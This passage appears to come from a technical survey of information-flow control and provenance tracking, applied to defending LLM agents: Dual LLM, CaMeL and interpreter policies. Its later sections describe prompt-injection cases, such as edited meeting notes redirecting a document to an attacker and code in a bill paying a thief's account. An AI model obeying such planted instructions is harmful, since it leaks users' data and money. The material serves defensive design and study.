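The clause for functions is the one that matters for code that handles other code. The term `bind b = balance in (λp. η{S} (p > b))` returns a function that contains the balance. The function's type, $\text{int} \to T_{\{S\}}(\text{bool})$, is protected at {S}, so the checker accepts the term without a wrapper around the function. Anybody may hold the function, because they can learn about the balance only by calling it, and the result is always wrapped. In 2026, systems for generated code use a similar idea when they protect provenance by hiding the constructors of ordinary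 types.

DCC also raises false alarms. It rejects `bind y = large in true` because the result has a sum type, even though the term reveals nothing about `large`. Chaudhuri describes a more permissive version that accepts the term. This version checks separately whether an expression releases protected data and whether it branches on protected data, and `true` does neither.

The soundness argument is shorter than the induction over program steps that the 1996 type system needed. It treats each type as a set of values together with, for each observer, a relation between the values that observer cannot tell apart. An observer who may not read secrets cannot tell any two values of $T_{\{S\}}(\text{bool})$ apart, but can tell true from false in plain `bool`. Every well-typed program corresponds to a function that preserves these relations, so a program from $T_{\{S\}}(\text{bool})$ to `bool` must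 be constant, giving the same answer for both secrets. Abadi, Banerjee and colleagues used such a model to prove noninterference for each of the calculi they translated.

Choudhury calls DCC's rule for `bind` nonstandard because it relies on the separate list of protected types, and he derives that list from more general ideas in category theory. He also points out that DCC restricts only how data leaves a protected place. DCC cannot express Davies's calculus for binding times, which restricts how data enters, but Choudhury's own calculus covers both. *A Dependent Dependency Calculus (Extended Version)* (2022) gives a level to the expression being checked and to every variable, so each typing judgement means that a given observer may see a given expression.

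JFlow, which Myers published in 1999, is much closer than any of these to a language people use to write applications. It adds labels to Java's types and covers objects, subclasses and exceptions. The compiler infers many labels, so programmers do not have to write them all. A JFlow program can also examine labels while it runs, which is necessary when, for instance, a file's permissions are unknown until the program opens it. Myers did not prove noninterference for the whole language. Among the systems built for agents, too, proofs exist for small calculi but not for large languages.

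### Where a value came from, and why it is there

Database researchers wanted to record more of a value's history than a label holds. For example, a scientist who finds a wrong figure in a query's output needs to trace it to the wrong entry in the input. *Provenance as Dependency Analysis* (Cheney, Ahmed and Acar, 2007) describes two forms of provenance that Buneman and colleagues introduced in 2001. *Where-provenance* identifies the part of the input from which the query copied a given part of the output. *Why-provenance* is a set of witnesses, each a portion of the input that is enough by itself to explain that part of the output.

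An invented example shows the difference. An agent keeps a table of account numbers and a table of companies with which the user has a contract. Each row has a letter as its name:

| Table | Company | Account | Where the row came from | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | City Power | 4711 | the December bill | a |
| Accounts | City Water | 4711 | the user's address book | b |
| Accounts | City Gas | 9020 | an unsolicited email | c |
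| Contracts | City Power | | the user's records | p |
| Contracts | City Water | | the user's records | w |
| Contracts | City Gas | | the user's records | g |

City Power and City Water share an account. The agent asks for the accounts of companies under contract:

```
SELECT Accounts.account
FROM Accounts, Contracts
WHERE Accounts.company = Contracts.company
```

The number 4711 appears in the output twice, once for each company. The where-provenance of the first copy is the account field of row a, and that of the second is the account field of row b. Neither includes the contracts, although 4711 would not appear without them. The why-provenance of 4711 has two witnesses, {a, p} and {b, w}.

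Both forms can depend on the wording of the query. A query that selects the payments in euros could return the currency column or the constant "EUR". The output is the same, but "EUR" has a source in the table only in the first case. Cheney and colleagues consider this a serious problem, because database systems rewrite queries to make them faster, which may change the provenance.

### One query, several annotations

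Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen's provenance semirings, also from 2007, combine the rows' names by arithmetic. When a query joins two rows, it multiplies their annotations. When it can produce the same output row in several ways, it adds the annotations of those ways. For the query above, this gives

$$4711:\; a \cdot p + b \cdot w \qquad\qquad 9020:\; c \cdot g.$$

A semiring is a set with an addition and a multiplication that obey the usual laws, including distributivity, but need not allow subtraction or division. The natural numbers are one example. Because a query uses only these two operations, the agent can run it once with letters in place of values, substitute values from any semiring later, and get the same answer as if it had run the query on those values directly.

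For taint, replace each letter by a label and read both operations as the join. (The semiring also needs an extra element for absent rows.) Rows a and c are {U} and the rest are {}:

$$4711:\; (\{U\} \sqcup \{\}) \sqcup (\{\} \sqcup \{\}) = \{U\} \qquad\qquad 9020:\; \{U\} \sqcup \{\} = \{U\}.$$

Both accounts come out untrusted, so a payment tool that requires a trusted recipient would refuse both.

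Replacing each letter with the number of copies of its row counts the derivations of each account, which is the number of times the query returns it. With one copy of each row, the count is 1·1 + 1·1 = 2 for 4711 and 1·1 = 1 for 9020. A plan that sends a payment for every row it receives would pay 4711 twice, and no taint label would reveal this.

The polynomial also supports a finer judgement about trust. Read multiplication as the join, as before, but addition as the meet:

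$$4711:\; (\{U\} \sqcup \{\}) \sqcap (\{\} \sqcup \{\}) = \{\} \qquad\qquad 9020:\; \{U\}.$$

Now 4711 is trusted and 9020 is not. This is sound as a claim about whether an account appears in the output. The address book and the user's records are enough to produce 4711, so it appears whatever an attacker writes in the bill, whereas 9020 appears only because of the email.

Each way of recording the history of 4711 follows from the one above it in this table, but nobody can work back up:

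| Record | Value for 4711 | A question it can answer and the next cannot |
|---|---|---|
| polynomial | a·p + b·w | How many times does the account appear? |
| witnesses | {a, p}, {b, w} | Are trusted rows enough to produce it? |
| set of rows | {a, b, p, w} | Was the December bill involved? |
| taint | {U} | |

Semirings are limited as a foundation for tracking whole programs. Cheney and colleagues note that semirings annotate rows rather than individual fields, and do not handle negation or aggregation. In this form, they cannot cover a query for companies *without* a contract or for an average bill.

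### Provenance as dependency

Cheney and colleagues therefore start from how a change in the input would affect the output. In their example, a database query computes the average molecular weight of the proteins in each reaction, and one average is negative because a protein's weight is recorded as −700. That average depends on the weights used to compute it. It also depends on the identifiers the query compared to match proteins with reactions, since changing an identifier could change the average. It does not depend on the proteins' names.

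They give each part of the input its own name, and the query passes sets of these names to the output. The result is *dependency-correct* if changing one part of the input can affect only those parts of the output whose sets include its name. This condition has the same form as noninterference, with each part of the input treated in turn as the secret.

It also provides the formal link between provenance and taint. Write $\text{dep}(o)$ for the set of names on an output $o$, and $\ell(i)$ for the label of input $i$. Then

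$$\text{taint}(o) = \bigsqcup_{i \,\in\, \text{dep}(o)} \ell(i).$$

If the names are dependency-correct, these labels satisfy noninterference. An observer who may see $o$ may also see every input named on $o$. Changing a hidden input cannot affect $o$, because its name is not on $o$, and the same holds when several hidden inputs change one after another. The bank's policy can also change after the run. If the user later decides to distrust the address book, the harness recomputes the labels from the stored names, whereas a harness that had stored only {U} or {} would have to run the plan again.

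Cheney and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute the most precise annotations, the smallest dependency-correct sets, for every query. The same kind of limit led Denning and Denning to accept false alarms. Cheney and colleagues offer two approximations and prove both correct. One tracks names while the query runs, and the other works them out from types beforehand but is less accurate. Their prototype gave reasonable results on small examples.

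### Traces

By 2013, the field had many kinds of provenance, each with its own tracking rules. In *A Core Calculus for Provenance*, Acar, Ahmed and colleagues (2013) gave them a common calculus, as DCC had done for dependency analyses. Their language, Transparent ML, has first-class functions and recursion. Running a program produces a value and a *trace*, a detailed record of the evaluation that mirrors the rules used at each step. Separate procedures then extract the requested form of provenance from the trace.

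One of their examples applies a function to each number in the list [1, 2, 3]:

```
y = 2
f x = if x = y then y else x + 1
```

Call the inputs in the list L1, L2 and L3, and let L be the input `y`. The result is [2, 2, 4], and the trace yields three accounts of it:

| Output | Where-provenance | Dependency provenance | Expression provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | L1, L | L1 + 1 |
| 2 | L | L2, L | L |
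| 4 | none | L3, L | L3 + 1 |

The first two outputs are equal, but the program computed one and copied the other. The program compared L2 with `y` and then returned `y` as the second output, so L2 affects that output through an implicit flow. Only dependency provenance records this. Where-provenance and expression provenance track only explicit flows, so neither could support a proof of noninterference.

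Correctness means something different for each form of provenance. Where-provenance is correct if the input it names holds the output value. Expression provenance is correct if evaluating the recorded expression on the inputs gives the output, so if the expression is L3 + 1 and L3 is 3, the output must be 4. Dependency provenance is correct if rerunning the program with changes only to inputs outside the recorded set leaves the output the same. A trace is correct if replaying it on the same inputs gives the same result. Since it contains only the branches that the run took, it cannot replace the program on inputs that would take a different branch.

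A correct provenance record may not show how a result was computed. Another of their functions takes the triples (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) and returns [6, 6]. Dependency provenance attributes both sixes to the first triple, but the function may have added the three numbers, multiplied them, or tested them and returned the constant 6. Expression provenance would distinguish these cases. Scientific workflow systems use it heavily, with calls to external programs in place of additions, and a log of an agent's tool calls can have the same form. Full traces may be impractical to store, and Acar and colleagues propose them for defining and comparing forms of provenance, without recommending that real systems build them.

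### When the record itself leaks

Acar and colleagues describe two provenance failures, one from too little provenance and one from too much. In 2008, an undated story about United Airlines' near-bankruptcy in 2002 appeared on the main page of Google News, and the company's shares fell sharply within hours. In 2003, a British government document on intelligence about Iraq went online as a Word file whose change history contained the names of supposedly secret contributors.

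A small program of theirs shows that a record can leak even when the output does not:

```
if x ≠ 1 then (y, y) else (z, w)
```

Alice can see `z` and `w`, which are both 42, but she can't see `x` or `y`. If the program returns (42, 42), she cannot tell which branch ran, because `y` might be 42 too. But if she also receives where-provenance, she sees that the two copies of 42 came from different inputs. Only the second branch could have produced that result, so she learns that `x` is 1. Dependency provenance and expression provenance also reveal this.

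The same thing could happen with the bill. Suppose the plan copies the note from one of two template files, depending on whether the bill exceeds half of the balance, and both files contain the word "thanks". The payee learns nothing from the note, but a payment record that names the template file reveals the result of the comparison. The harness would have to give the record the comparison's label, {U, S}, and withhold the record from the payee.

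Acar and colleagues define the two competing goals, disclosure and obfuscation, in terms of views. A view is the part of a trace that somebody receives. It *discloses* a fact if any two traces with the same view agree on that fact. It *obfuscates* the fact if, for every trace, another trace with the same view gives the opposite answer. A view that determines the answer for some runs but not others does neither. In Alice's program, no view that includes any of the three forms of provenance obfuscates whether `x` is 1. Acar and colleagues give partial solutions to the general problem of disclosing one fact while obfuscating another, which work by removing parts of the trace before anyone sees it.

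## 2009–2016: tracking at run time and code that arrives at run time

A type checker needs the text of a program, but a web page often starts running before all of its code has arrived. A page with an embedded map loads a script from the map's provider, and when the user moves the map, the script requests new code and runs it. Browsers gave such scripts access to the whole page, including the user's private data. In *Tight Enforcement of Information-Release Policies for Dynamic Languages* (2009), Askarov and Sabelfeld wanted a policy to release only the coordinates the map has to display. They pointed out that enforcement then has to cover code generated after the page loads.

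JavaScript, the language of these scripts, also has a function, `eval`, that runs a string as a program. If a script contains `eval(reply)`, a checker that runs before the script does cannot determine which variables the code in `reply` will assign or what it will send. The checker must either reject the page or assume that the code does everything it could.

A monitor checks each instruction just before running it, so it can check code that arrives at run time. Sabelfeld and Russo's *From dynamic to static and back* (2009) showed that a monitor for a simple imperative language can guarantee termination-insensitive noninterference, just as Denning and Denning's check does. The common view had been that a monitor could not handle implicit flows without help from static analysis. In Sabelfeld and Russo's result, however, each variable keeps one label throughout the run. JavaScript programs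 declare no labels, so a practical monitor for them has to be *flow-sensitive*, meaning that a variable's label changes with its contents.

### The leak through the branch not taken

Fenton's program from the early 1970s defeats the obvious flow-sensitive monitor. In this version, `x` is a secret boolean with the label {S}:

```
1  y = true
2  z = true
3  if x: y = false
4  if y: z = false
5  return z
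```

The naive monitor labels each assigned variable with the join of the value's label and the pc label. It does not update labels for assignments that the run skips.

| After line | If `x` is false | If `x` is true |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | `y` = true {}, `z` = true {} | `y` = true {}, `z` = true {} |
| 3 | `y` = true {} | `y` = false {S} |
| 4 | `z` = false {} | `z` = true {} |
| 5 | returns false {} | returns true {} |

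The program returns a copy of `x` with a public label. When `x` is false, the run skips the assignment on line 3, so `y` stays public even though its value depends on `x`. Line 4 then branches on `y` with a public pc and changes `z`. When `x` is true, `y` becomes secret, but line 4 assigns nothing, so `z` stays public.

The second variable is essential. If the program returned `y`, a public observer would see true in one run but could not be shown the value in the other, and termination-insensitive guarantees allow that kind of leak. With `z`, both runs finish with a public answer, and a program can repeat this for every bit of a longer secret. The interpreter of CaMeL, an agent defence from 2025, allows the same kind of leak, as Garby and colleagues show with a plan that reveals whether an account balance exceeds a threshold.

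Noninterference is a property of pairs of runs, but a monitor observes only one run, so to be safe it has to enforce a stricter condition on that run.

### No-sensitive-upgrade

Austin and Flanagan (2009), in *Efficient purely-dynamic information flow analysis*, used a condition called *no-sensitive-upgrade*. Before an assignment to $y$, the monitor compares the pc with the label of what $y$ currently holds, and it stops the program unless

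$$pc \sqsubseteq \ell(y).$$

A branch on a secret may therefore change only variables that were already secret. This is the confinement lemma from the 1996 proof, enforced at run time. In Fenton's program, the monitor stops the program at line 3 if `x` is true, because the pc is {S} and `y` is public. If `x` is false, the program returns false as before. An observer can still learn `x` from whether the monitor stops the program, but never gets a public copy of it.

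The check adds little overhead, and Austin and Flanagan reduced it further by leaving labels implicit wherever possible. However, the monitor also stops harmless programs. Bichhawat, Rajani and colleagues point out that the monitor stops a program even if it never uses the upgraded variable again.

The bill-paying plan shows how much can depend on the way a model writes its code. Suppose the plan sets the note to "normal" first and changes it to "large" inside an `if`. The monitor stops that plan whenever the bill exceeds half of the balance, even if the note stays in the user's own records. The check passes if the model writes the choice as one expression:

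```
note = "large" if amount > balance / 2 else "normal"
```

Here the branch produces a value labelled {U, S}, and the assignment happens after the branch has ended, so the pc is {} again.

### Permissive upgrade

No-sensitive-upgrade stops some programs too early. Austin and Flanagan's *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* gives the example of a program that sets `y` to false if the secret is true, and then sets `y` to true regardless. The program always returns true, but no-sensitive-upgrade stops it at the first assignment.

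Their *permissive upgrade* allows the assignment but gives `y` a special label, P, for "partially leaked", which means that `y` depends on a secret in this run and may have a public label in another. A program may copy or overwrite a P value, but the monitor stops the program if it branches on the value, calls it as a function or uses it as the address for an assignment. The harmless program now finishes. Fenton's program gets past line 3 and stops at line 4, where it branches on `y`.

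A programmer can prevent that second stop by marking `y` as secret just before line 4. The mark takes effect in both runs, including the one that skipped line 3, so `y` then has the same label in both. Line 4 then executes with a secret pc whenever it changes `z`, and `z` gets the label P.

Austin and Flanagan proposed placing these marks automatically. A website would first release its program with a monitor that inserts a mark wherever it would otherwise have stopped the program. This monitor gives no guarantee. Once new marks stop appearing, which must happen eventually because the program is finite, the website switches to the strict monitor. The method suits a page that thousands of people load unchanged, but marks cannot accumulate this way when an agent writes a new plan for each request.

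The soundness proof also becomes harder. Usually, looking the same to a public observer is an equivalence relation on values. With P, the relation is not transitive, because a public true matches a partially leaked false, which matches a public false, but a public true does not match a public false. Austin and Flanagan therefore had to replace part of the standard argument with a separate relation describing how a secret branch may change memory.

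### Faceted values

Both checks protect secrets by stopping some runs. Austin and Flanagan, in *Multiple Facets for Dynamic Information Flow* (2012), avoid these stops by keeping two values where the checks keep one. A *faceted value* ⟨S ? a : b⟩ appears as a to observers who may see the secret and as b to everyone else. If a secret has no public counterpart, its public facet is undefined, written ⊥.

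If `x` is true, line 3 of Fenton's program changes `y` only for observers who may see `x`, so `y` becomes ⟨S ? false : true⟩. At line 4, the interpreter takes the branch for public observers alone, and `z` becomes ⟨S ? true : false⟩. Here are all four treatments of that run:

| | Naive | No-sensitive-upgrade | Permissive upgrade | Faceted values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `y` after line 3 | false {S} | program stops | false, label P | ⟨S ? false : true⟩ |
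| `z` after line 4 | true {} | | program stops | ⟨S ? true : false⟩ |
| Public observer sees | true | no result | no result | false |
| Public observer sees if `x` is false | false | false | false | false |

Only faceted values give the public observer the same result whether `x` is true or false. Austin and Flanagan also prove that if a program finishes under either of the two stricter monitors, it gives the same result under faceted evaluation.

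Their proof of noninterference is unusually short. $L(v)$ denotes what an observer $L$ sees of $v$. By the main theorem, called the projection theorem, if a faceted run of program $e$ turns memory $\Sigma$ into $\Sigma'$, then an ordinary run of $L(e)$ turns $L(\Sigma)$ into $L(\Sigma')$. Two faceted memories that look the same to $L$ project to the same ordinary memory. A deterministic program started twice from the same memory ends in the same state, so the resulting faceted memories also look the same to $L$. The step that relies on determinism, like the 1996 theorem, fails once a program calls a model that samples its replies.

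This requires the interpreter to run some code twice. With $n$ parties who each have private data, one faceted run may have to simulate $2^n$ ordinary ones, although it splits only where the facets differ. Austin and Flanagan timed a program that computes eight hashes. With no private inputs the faceted version took 311 seconds, and with eight parties it took 614. An alternative, secure multi-execution, runs a separate copy of the whole program for each combination of permissions. On four processor cores it took 283 seconds with no private inputs, but 1,982 with five parties and more than an hour with six.

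Austin and Flanagan also put faceted values into Firefox and tested them on an attack. Injected code intercepted a user's password, wrote it into an attribute of a page element, read it back through another route, and put it in the address of an image on the attacker's server. Passing the password through the page could have removed a label kept only on the program's variables. Their modified browser stored both facets in the page, so the attacker's server received only the public one. An agent that saves a tainted value to a file and reads it back later needs the same precaution.

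Exceptions were harder to handle, and the 2012 implementation halted if an exception might leak information. *Multiple Facets for Dynamic Information Flow with Exceptions* (Austin, Schmitz and Flanagan, 2017) extended the approach to exceptions.

Facets have another drawback for agents besides their running time. A public facet is useful only if a harmless value can stand in for the secret. A payment could still go through with a note computed from a made-up balance, though the note might be false. An untrusted account number has no such substitute, so a bank tool that read only the trusted facet of `iban` would find ⊥ and could not make the payment.

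### Why a monitor cannot simply be better than a type checker

When labels are fixed, a monitor accepts every run of the programs a simple type checker accepts, and more, because it can ignore a bad instruction that the run never reaches. Russo and Sabelfeld proved in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis* (2010) that the same does not hold when labels change.

They compare monitors with a flow-sensitive type system by Hunt and Sands, which updates the variables' labels after each command. They call a monitor purely dynamic if its decisions never depend on instructions further ahead or in a branch that the run doesn't take. They prove that any sound, purely dynamic monitor must interfere with some programs that the type system accepts.

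The proof uses three short programs. Let `h` be secret, and let `b` and `l` be public variables that start at 0. The first program leaks `h` in Fenton's way:

```
if h = 1 then b := 1 else skip;
if b ≠ 1 then l := 1 else skip;
output l
```

If `skip` replaces `l := 1`, the program is harmless because it always outputs 0. The type checker accepts this version, so the monitor must too. When `h` is 1, `b` is 1 and the run never reaches the replaced statement. A purely dynamic monitor can't distinguish this run from the leaky program's run with the same input, so it must let the leaky program output 0.

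A second variant keeps `l := 1` but replaces `b := 1` with `skip`. It is also harmless, because it always outputs 1. When `h` is 0, the run skips the branch containing the replacement, so the monitor must also let the leaky program output 1. The monitor therefore lets the leaky program output either 0 or 1 depending on the secret, which contradicts soundness.

Russo and Sabelfeld found this flaw in a semantics published by Ørbæk. The semantics tracked trust at run time, but a variant of Fenton's program let untrusted data determine the value of a variable that still counted as trusted at the end.

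Russo and Sabelfeld describe a *hybrid* monitor that gets around the theorem by inspecting the branch not taken whenever a program branches on a secret. The monitor lists the variables that the skipped branch could have assigned and marks them as secret when the two branches rejoin. In Fenton's program, `y` becomes secret after line 3 and `z` after line 4, whatever `x` is. Both runs finish and return a value labelled {S}. Hybrid monitors of this kind are sound and accept more than the type system does.

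When a hybrid monitor detects that an output would leak a secret, it can stop the program, suppress the output, or send a default value instead. Sending a default value is unsafe inside a branch that depends on a secret. If a program outputs 1 when a secret is true and does nothing otherwise, replacing the 1 with a 0 still reveals that the secret is true. An agent harness that replaces a forbidden message with "message withheld" could leak in the same way.

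The hybrid method needs the text of the skipped branch. Consider

```
if balance > 1000: eval(ask_model("Write code to handle this bill", bill))
```

If the balance is 800, the plan never requests the code, so the monitor has no text to examine. It would have to assume that the missing code could have assigned any variable within its reach. No-sensitive-upgrade avoids this problem because it does not examine skipped branches.

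### Rules for code that arrives as a string

Researchers tried several ways of extending the older methods to `eval`. In 2009, Chugh and colleagues published a staged analysis for JavaScript that, as Austin and Flanagan describe it, treats dynamically evaluated code as "holes" in the program. The first stage analyses the available code and works out what the code filling each hole must not do. When that code arrives, the browser needs to check only the new code. Askarov and Sabelfeld combined a monitor with a static analysis that runs on each new piece of code once its text exists.

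A purely dynamic monitor can handle `eval` with one rule. If the string has the label $\ell$, the code in it runs with that label added to the pc:

$$\frac{e \;\Downarrow\; \ell : s \qquad \text{parse}(s) = c \qquad c \text{ runs safely under } pc \sqcup \ell}{\text{eval}(e) \text{ runs safely under } pc}$$

The reason is the same as for a conditional. The condition of an `if` chooses between two pieces of code and influences everything the chosen piece does. The string passed to `eval` plays the same role, but it chooses among all possible programs. If a secret determines whether the string is `"y = false"` or `"y = y"`, then calling `eval` on it has the same effect as line 3 of Fenton's program. The monitor raises the pc to {S}, and the no-sensitive-upgrade rule stops the assignment to the public variable `y`.

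The rule also works for trust. Suppose the model writes code after reading the bill. The code string has the label {U}, so the code runs with {U} in its pc, and everything it assigns becomes untrusted. The code can still add up figures or sort a list. If it calls `send_money` with an account number written directly into the code, the monitor detects {U} in the pc and blocks the payment.

Hedin and Sabelfeld built a monitor for a core of JavaScript with `eval` in 2012. In 2014, they and their colleagues extended this work to JSFlow, an interpreter for the full language. Much of the work in this area dealt with other features of JavaScript. *Dynamic Information Flow Analysis for Featherweight JavaScript* (Austin, Disney and colleagues, 2011) handled objects that gain new fields while the program runs and inherit others from a chain of prototypes. A monitor can also be *inlined*, or written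 into the program itself, which avoids modifying the browser. Chudnov and Naumann's *Inlined Information Flow Monitoring for JavaScript* (2015) presented a monitor of this kind, based on no-sensitive-upgrade, and tested it on artificial pages that combine code from several providers. An inlined monitor must also add its checks to any string that reaches `eval`, or the new code would run unmonitored.

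### One label for everything read so far

Labelling every value is a lot of work for an interpreter. Some operating systems instead give a whole process one label, which rises as the process reads more sensitive files. In 2011, Stefan and colleagues published LIO, a library that brought this idea to the functional language Haskell.

An LIO program has a *current label* that covers everything it has read so far. Data from outside arrives as labelled values, which the program may store or pass on without reading their contents. It must call `unlabel` to use the contents, which raises the current label to its join with the value's label. The program may write to a channel only if the current label may flow to the channel's label. LIO has no separate pc because the current label already includes the data behind every branch.

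The current label never falls by itself, so a program that reads one secret could not send anything public afterwards. The operation `toLabeled` solves this by running sensitive work in a separate block. The program chooses a label for the block's result in advance. When the block ends, LIO checks that the current label may flow to the chosen one, seals the result in a container with that label, and restores the current label from before the block.

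Here is the note from the bill-paying plan in this style, with the current label after each step on the right. The names ending in `L` are labelled values:

```
1  amount <- unlabel amountL                   -- {U}
2  noteL  <- toLabeled {U,S} (do
3      balance <- unlabel balanceL             -- {U,S}
4      return (if amount > balance / 2
5              then "large" else "normal"))    -- {U}
6  send payee "We have received your bill."
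```

The payee's channel accepts data up to {U}, so line 6 succeeds. Without `toLabeled`, reading the balance would leave the current label at {U, S}, and LIO would block even this harmless sentence. The program can keep `noteL` and file it in the user's records, but opening it would raise the current label again.

A conversation with a model has much the same problem as an LIO program without `toLabeled`, and the plan's separate reading model solves it in much the same way.

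The programmer has to choose the label of a block's result in advance because a label can itself carry information. In basic LIO, a mutable variable also has a fixed label. Buiras, Stefan and Russo (2014), in *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems*, warn that letting labels change with no other safeguard creates a high-bandwidth covert channel. Fenton's program leaks this way when each of its two conditionals runs in its own `toLabeled` block. The first block raises the label of `y` only if `x` is true, and the second changes `z` only if `x` is false. The current label drops back after each block, so `z` ends up as a public copy of `x`. Buiras and colleagues extend LIO to handle changing labels safely.

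*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses the LIO library off the shelf for code that a model writes.

### What plain taint tracking guarantees

Most working taint trackers do none of this. Perl and Ruby have had taint tracking built in, and TaintDroid uses it to find phone apps that send the user's location to third parties. These tools track data through copying and computation but ignore branches, so Fenton's program, or even a single `if`, can leak data past them. Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues asked in *Explicit Secrecy* (2016) what such tools do guarantee.

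Their answer starts from one run. Record the assignments and outputs that the run performed, in order, and forget the conditions that led to them. The result is a straight-line program, which defines a function $f$ from starting memories to outputs. Now suppose an observer knows $f$ and sees its outputs. Starting from memory $s_0$, the memories that the observer still considers possible are

$$K(s_0, f) = \{\, s \;:\; s \sim s_0 \text{ and } f(s) \text{ gives the same outputs as } f(s_0) \,\},$$

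where $s \sim s_0$ means that the two memories agree on all public variables. A program satisfies *explicit secrecy* if, for every run and every $s_0$, this set contains all the memories with $s \sim s_0$. In other words, the outputs of the straight-line program rule out no value of the secret.

Take `h` as secret and `l` as public in this program:

```
if h = 0 then l := 1 else l := 2;
output l
```

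One run gives the straight-line program `l := 1; output l` and the other gives `l := 2; output l`. Neither uses `h`, so the original program satisfies explicit secrecy. The note in the bill-paying plan passes for the same reason. The original program still violates noninterference, because its output reveals whether `h` is 0.

One might expect explicit secrecy to be a weaker form of noninterference, but some programs satisfy noninterference and fail explicit secrecy:

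```
if h = 0 then output h else output 0
```

The program always outputs 0, so it leaks nothing. But one of its runs gives the straight-line program `output h`, which would reveal the secret if it started from any other memory. A taint tracker would raise an alarm here too, so Schoepe and colleagues consider the definition faithful to what these tools do. They prove that the core mechanisms of several well-known taint trackers satisfy it, and Costa and colleagues later chose it for their agent.

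How much protection this gives depends on who writes the code. An honest programmer rarely encodes a secret in a chain of branches by accident, but an attacker who controls the code can do it deliberately. Schoepe and colleagues say that ignoring implicit flows is most dangerous when the code is malicious. A plan written before the model has read any untrusted data is closer to the honest programmer's code. If the bill influenced the plan, an attacker may have helped write it.

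Explicit secrecy has a further weakness when programs build code at run time. To apply the definition, a language designer must decide which parts of a running program count as data and which as control. Counting everything as control makes explicit secrecy trivially true, and counting everything as data turns it into a form of noninterference. Schoepe and colleagues note that, with the usual division, the definition ignores implicit flows from code constructed at run time. Suppose a plan runs `eval(bill)`, and the bill contains a call to `send_money` with a thief's account number. Once the string becomes code, the account number is a constant in the program. The straight-line record of the run shows a payment to a fixed account and no data flowing from the bill. The run therefore satisfies the trust version of explicit secrecy, although the attacker chose the recipient.

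## 2023–2025: plans in restricted Python and the CaMeL interpreter

An attacker who writes the bill controls the code that runs in `eval(bill)`. If a model writes the plan without reading the bill, the attacker can't control the plan's code. Agent designers arrived at this separation between writing the plan and reading untrusted data in 2023, without any calculus or proof.

### Two models and a controller

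*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) divides an assistant's work between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and may use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools, and the designer should expect it to start producing malicious output at any moment. An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between them.

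For example, a user might ask for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email, store it as `$VAR1`, and have the quarantined model summarise it. The controller inserts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt, stores the summary as `$VAR2`, and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready. The privileged model then asks the controller to display `$VAR2`. It refers to the email and the summary by variable name and never sees their text.

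Willison allowed one exception, for cases where the quarantined model only sorts an email into one of a few fixed categories. The controller can check that the answer is one of those categories and pass it on. The attacker may still pick the category, but cannot get any other text past the check.

He also called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake in the controller could let untrusted text reach the privileged model. A malicious summary could also trick the user into leaking private data by presenting it as a meaningless code and asking them to paste it into a website.

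### A safe plan with an unsafe value

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, published in March 2025 by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, describes a further gap. In its example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, and the quarantined model extracts the name and address. But anyone who can edit the notes can plant an instruction that makes the quarantined model return a different address. The assistant then carries out the planned steps unchanged and sends the document to the attacker. Willison (2025) acknowledged in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that this gap was new to him.

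The account number on line 2 of the bill-paying plan has the same weakness. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) models it by letting the attacker choose the function that turns a question into an answer. That function can use everything in the question, including secrets. If a plan put the bill and the bank balance into one question, the answer could be an account number chosen by the thief or a sentence that states the balance.

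CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, keeps the two models and replaces the controller with an interpreter that tracks where each value came from.

### How CaMeL runs a plan

The privileged model receives the user's request and writes the whole plan as a Python program. Debenedetti and colleagues chose Python because language models write it well. Their interpreter uses Python's standard parser to turn the program into a tree, then evaluates the tree node by node so it can update its records at every operation.

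The interpreter accepts only part of Python. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) lists arbitrary `while` loops and uncontrolled `break` statements among the exclusions. A plan can go through a list of bills, but it can't repeat a step until some condition holds. This largely removes endless loops as a way to leak a secret, though a run can still stop early because of an error or a refused tool call.

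A plan calls the quarantined model like any other function and states the type of answer it expects, such as an email address. The type limits the damage a bad answer can do, but a thief's account number still has the right type. The quarantined model can be smaller than the privileged one and might even run on the user's own computer, in which case the company that hosts the privileged model would not need to see the user's files.

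Each value carries metadata that records where it came from (*sources*) and who may see it (*readers*). Debenedetti and colleagues call this metadata a capability, although in computer security the word usually means an unforgeable value that gives its holder a right.

The interpreter also keeps a graph of which values it computed from which others, so it can find everything an argument depends on before a tool call. Garby and colleagues model the metadata as a lattice of pairs. Combining two values adds up their sources and keeps only their common readers:

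$$(S_1, R_1) \sqcup (S_2, R_2) = (S_1 \cup S_2,\; R_1 \cap R_2).$$

The sources are thus a simple form of provenance, and the readers work like the audiences in Microsoft's email example.

CaMeL has two modes, which differ in how they treat branches. In normal mode the graph follows data only. In strict mode the interpreter also tags values with the conditions that controlled them, which makes it a monitor with a program-counter label. The difference shows up in the last two rows for the bill-paying plan. (Text that the privileged model wrote itself counts as trusted, so the table omits it as a source.)

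| Value | Sources | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| `bill`, `iban`, `amount` | the bill file | anyone |
| `balance` | the bank account | the user |
| `amount > balance / 2` | the bill file, the bank account | the user |
| `note`, normal mode | none | anyone |
| `note`, strict mode | the bill file, the bank account | the user |

### The check before a tool call

A policy in CaMeL is a Python function. It receives the name of the tool, the arguments and their metadata, and returns a decision with a reason. Here is an invented one for `send_money`, using rules from Garby and colleagues' version of the banking tools, which are slightly looser than CaMeL's own:

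```
def check_send_money(recipient, amount, subject):
    if not is_trusted(recipient):
        return Deny("the recipient comes from an untrusted source")
    if not (can_read(recipient, amount) and can_read(recipient, subject)):
        return Deny("the recipient may not see this data")
    return Allow()
```

When the plan reaches line 9, the first rule fails in both modes because `iban` came from the bill. The interpreter can then refuse the payment or ask the user to approve it. If the user recognises the account number and approves the recipient, the payment goes through in normal mode, and the payee learns something about the balance from the word "large". In strict mode the second rule still stops the payment, because only the user may see `note`.

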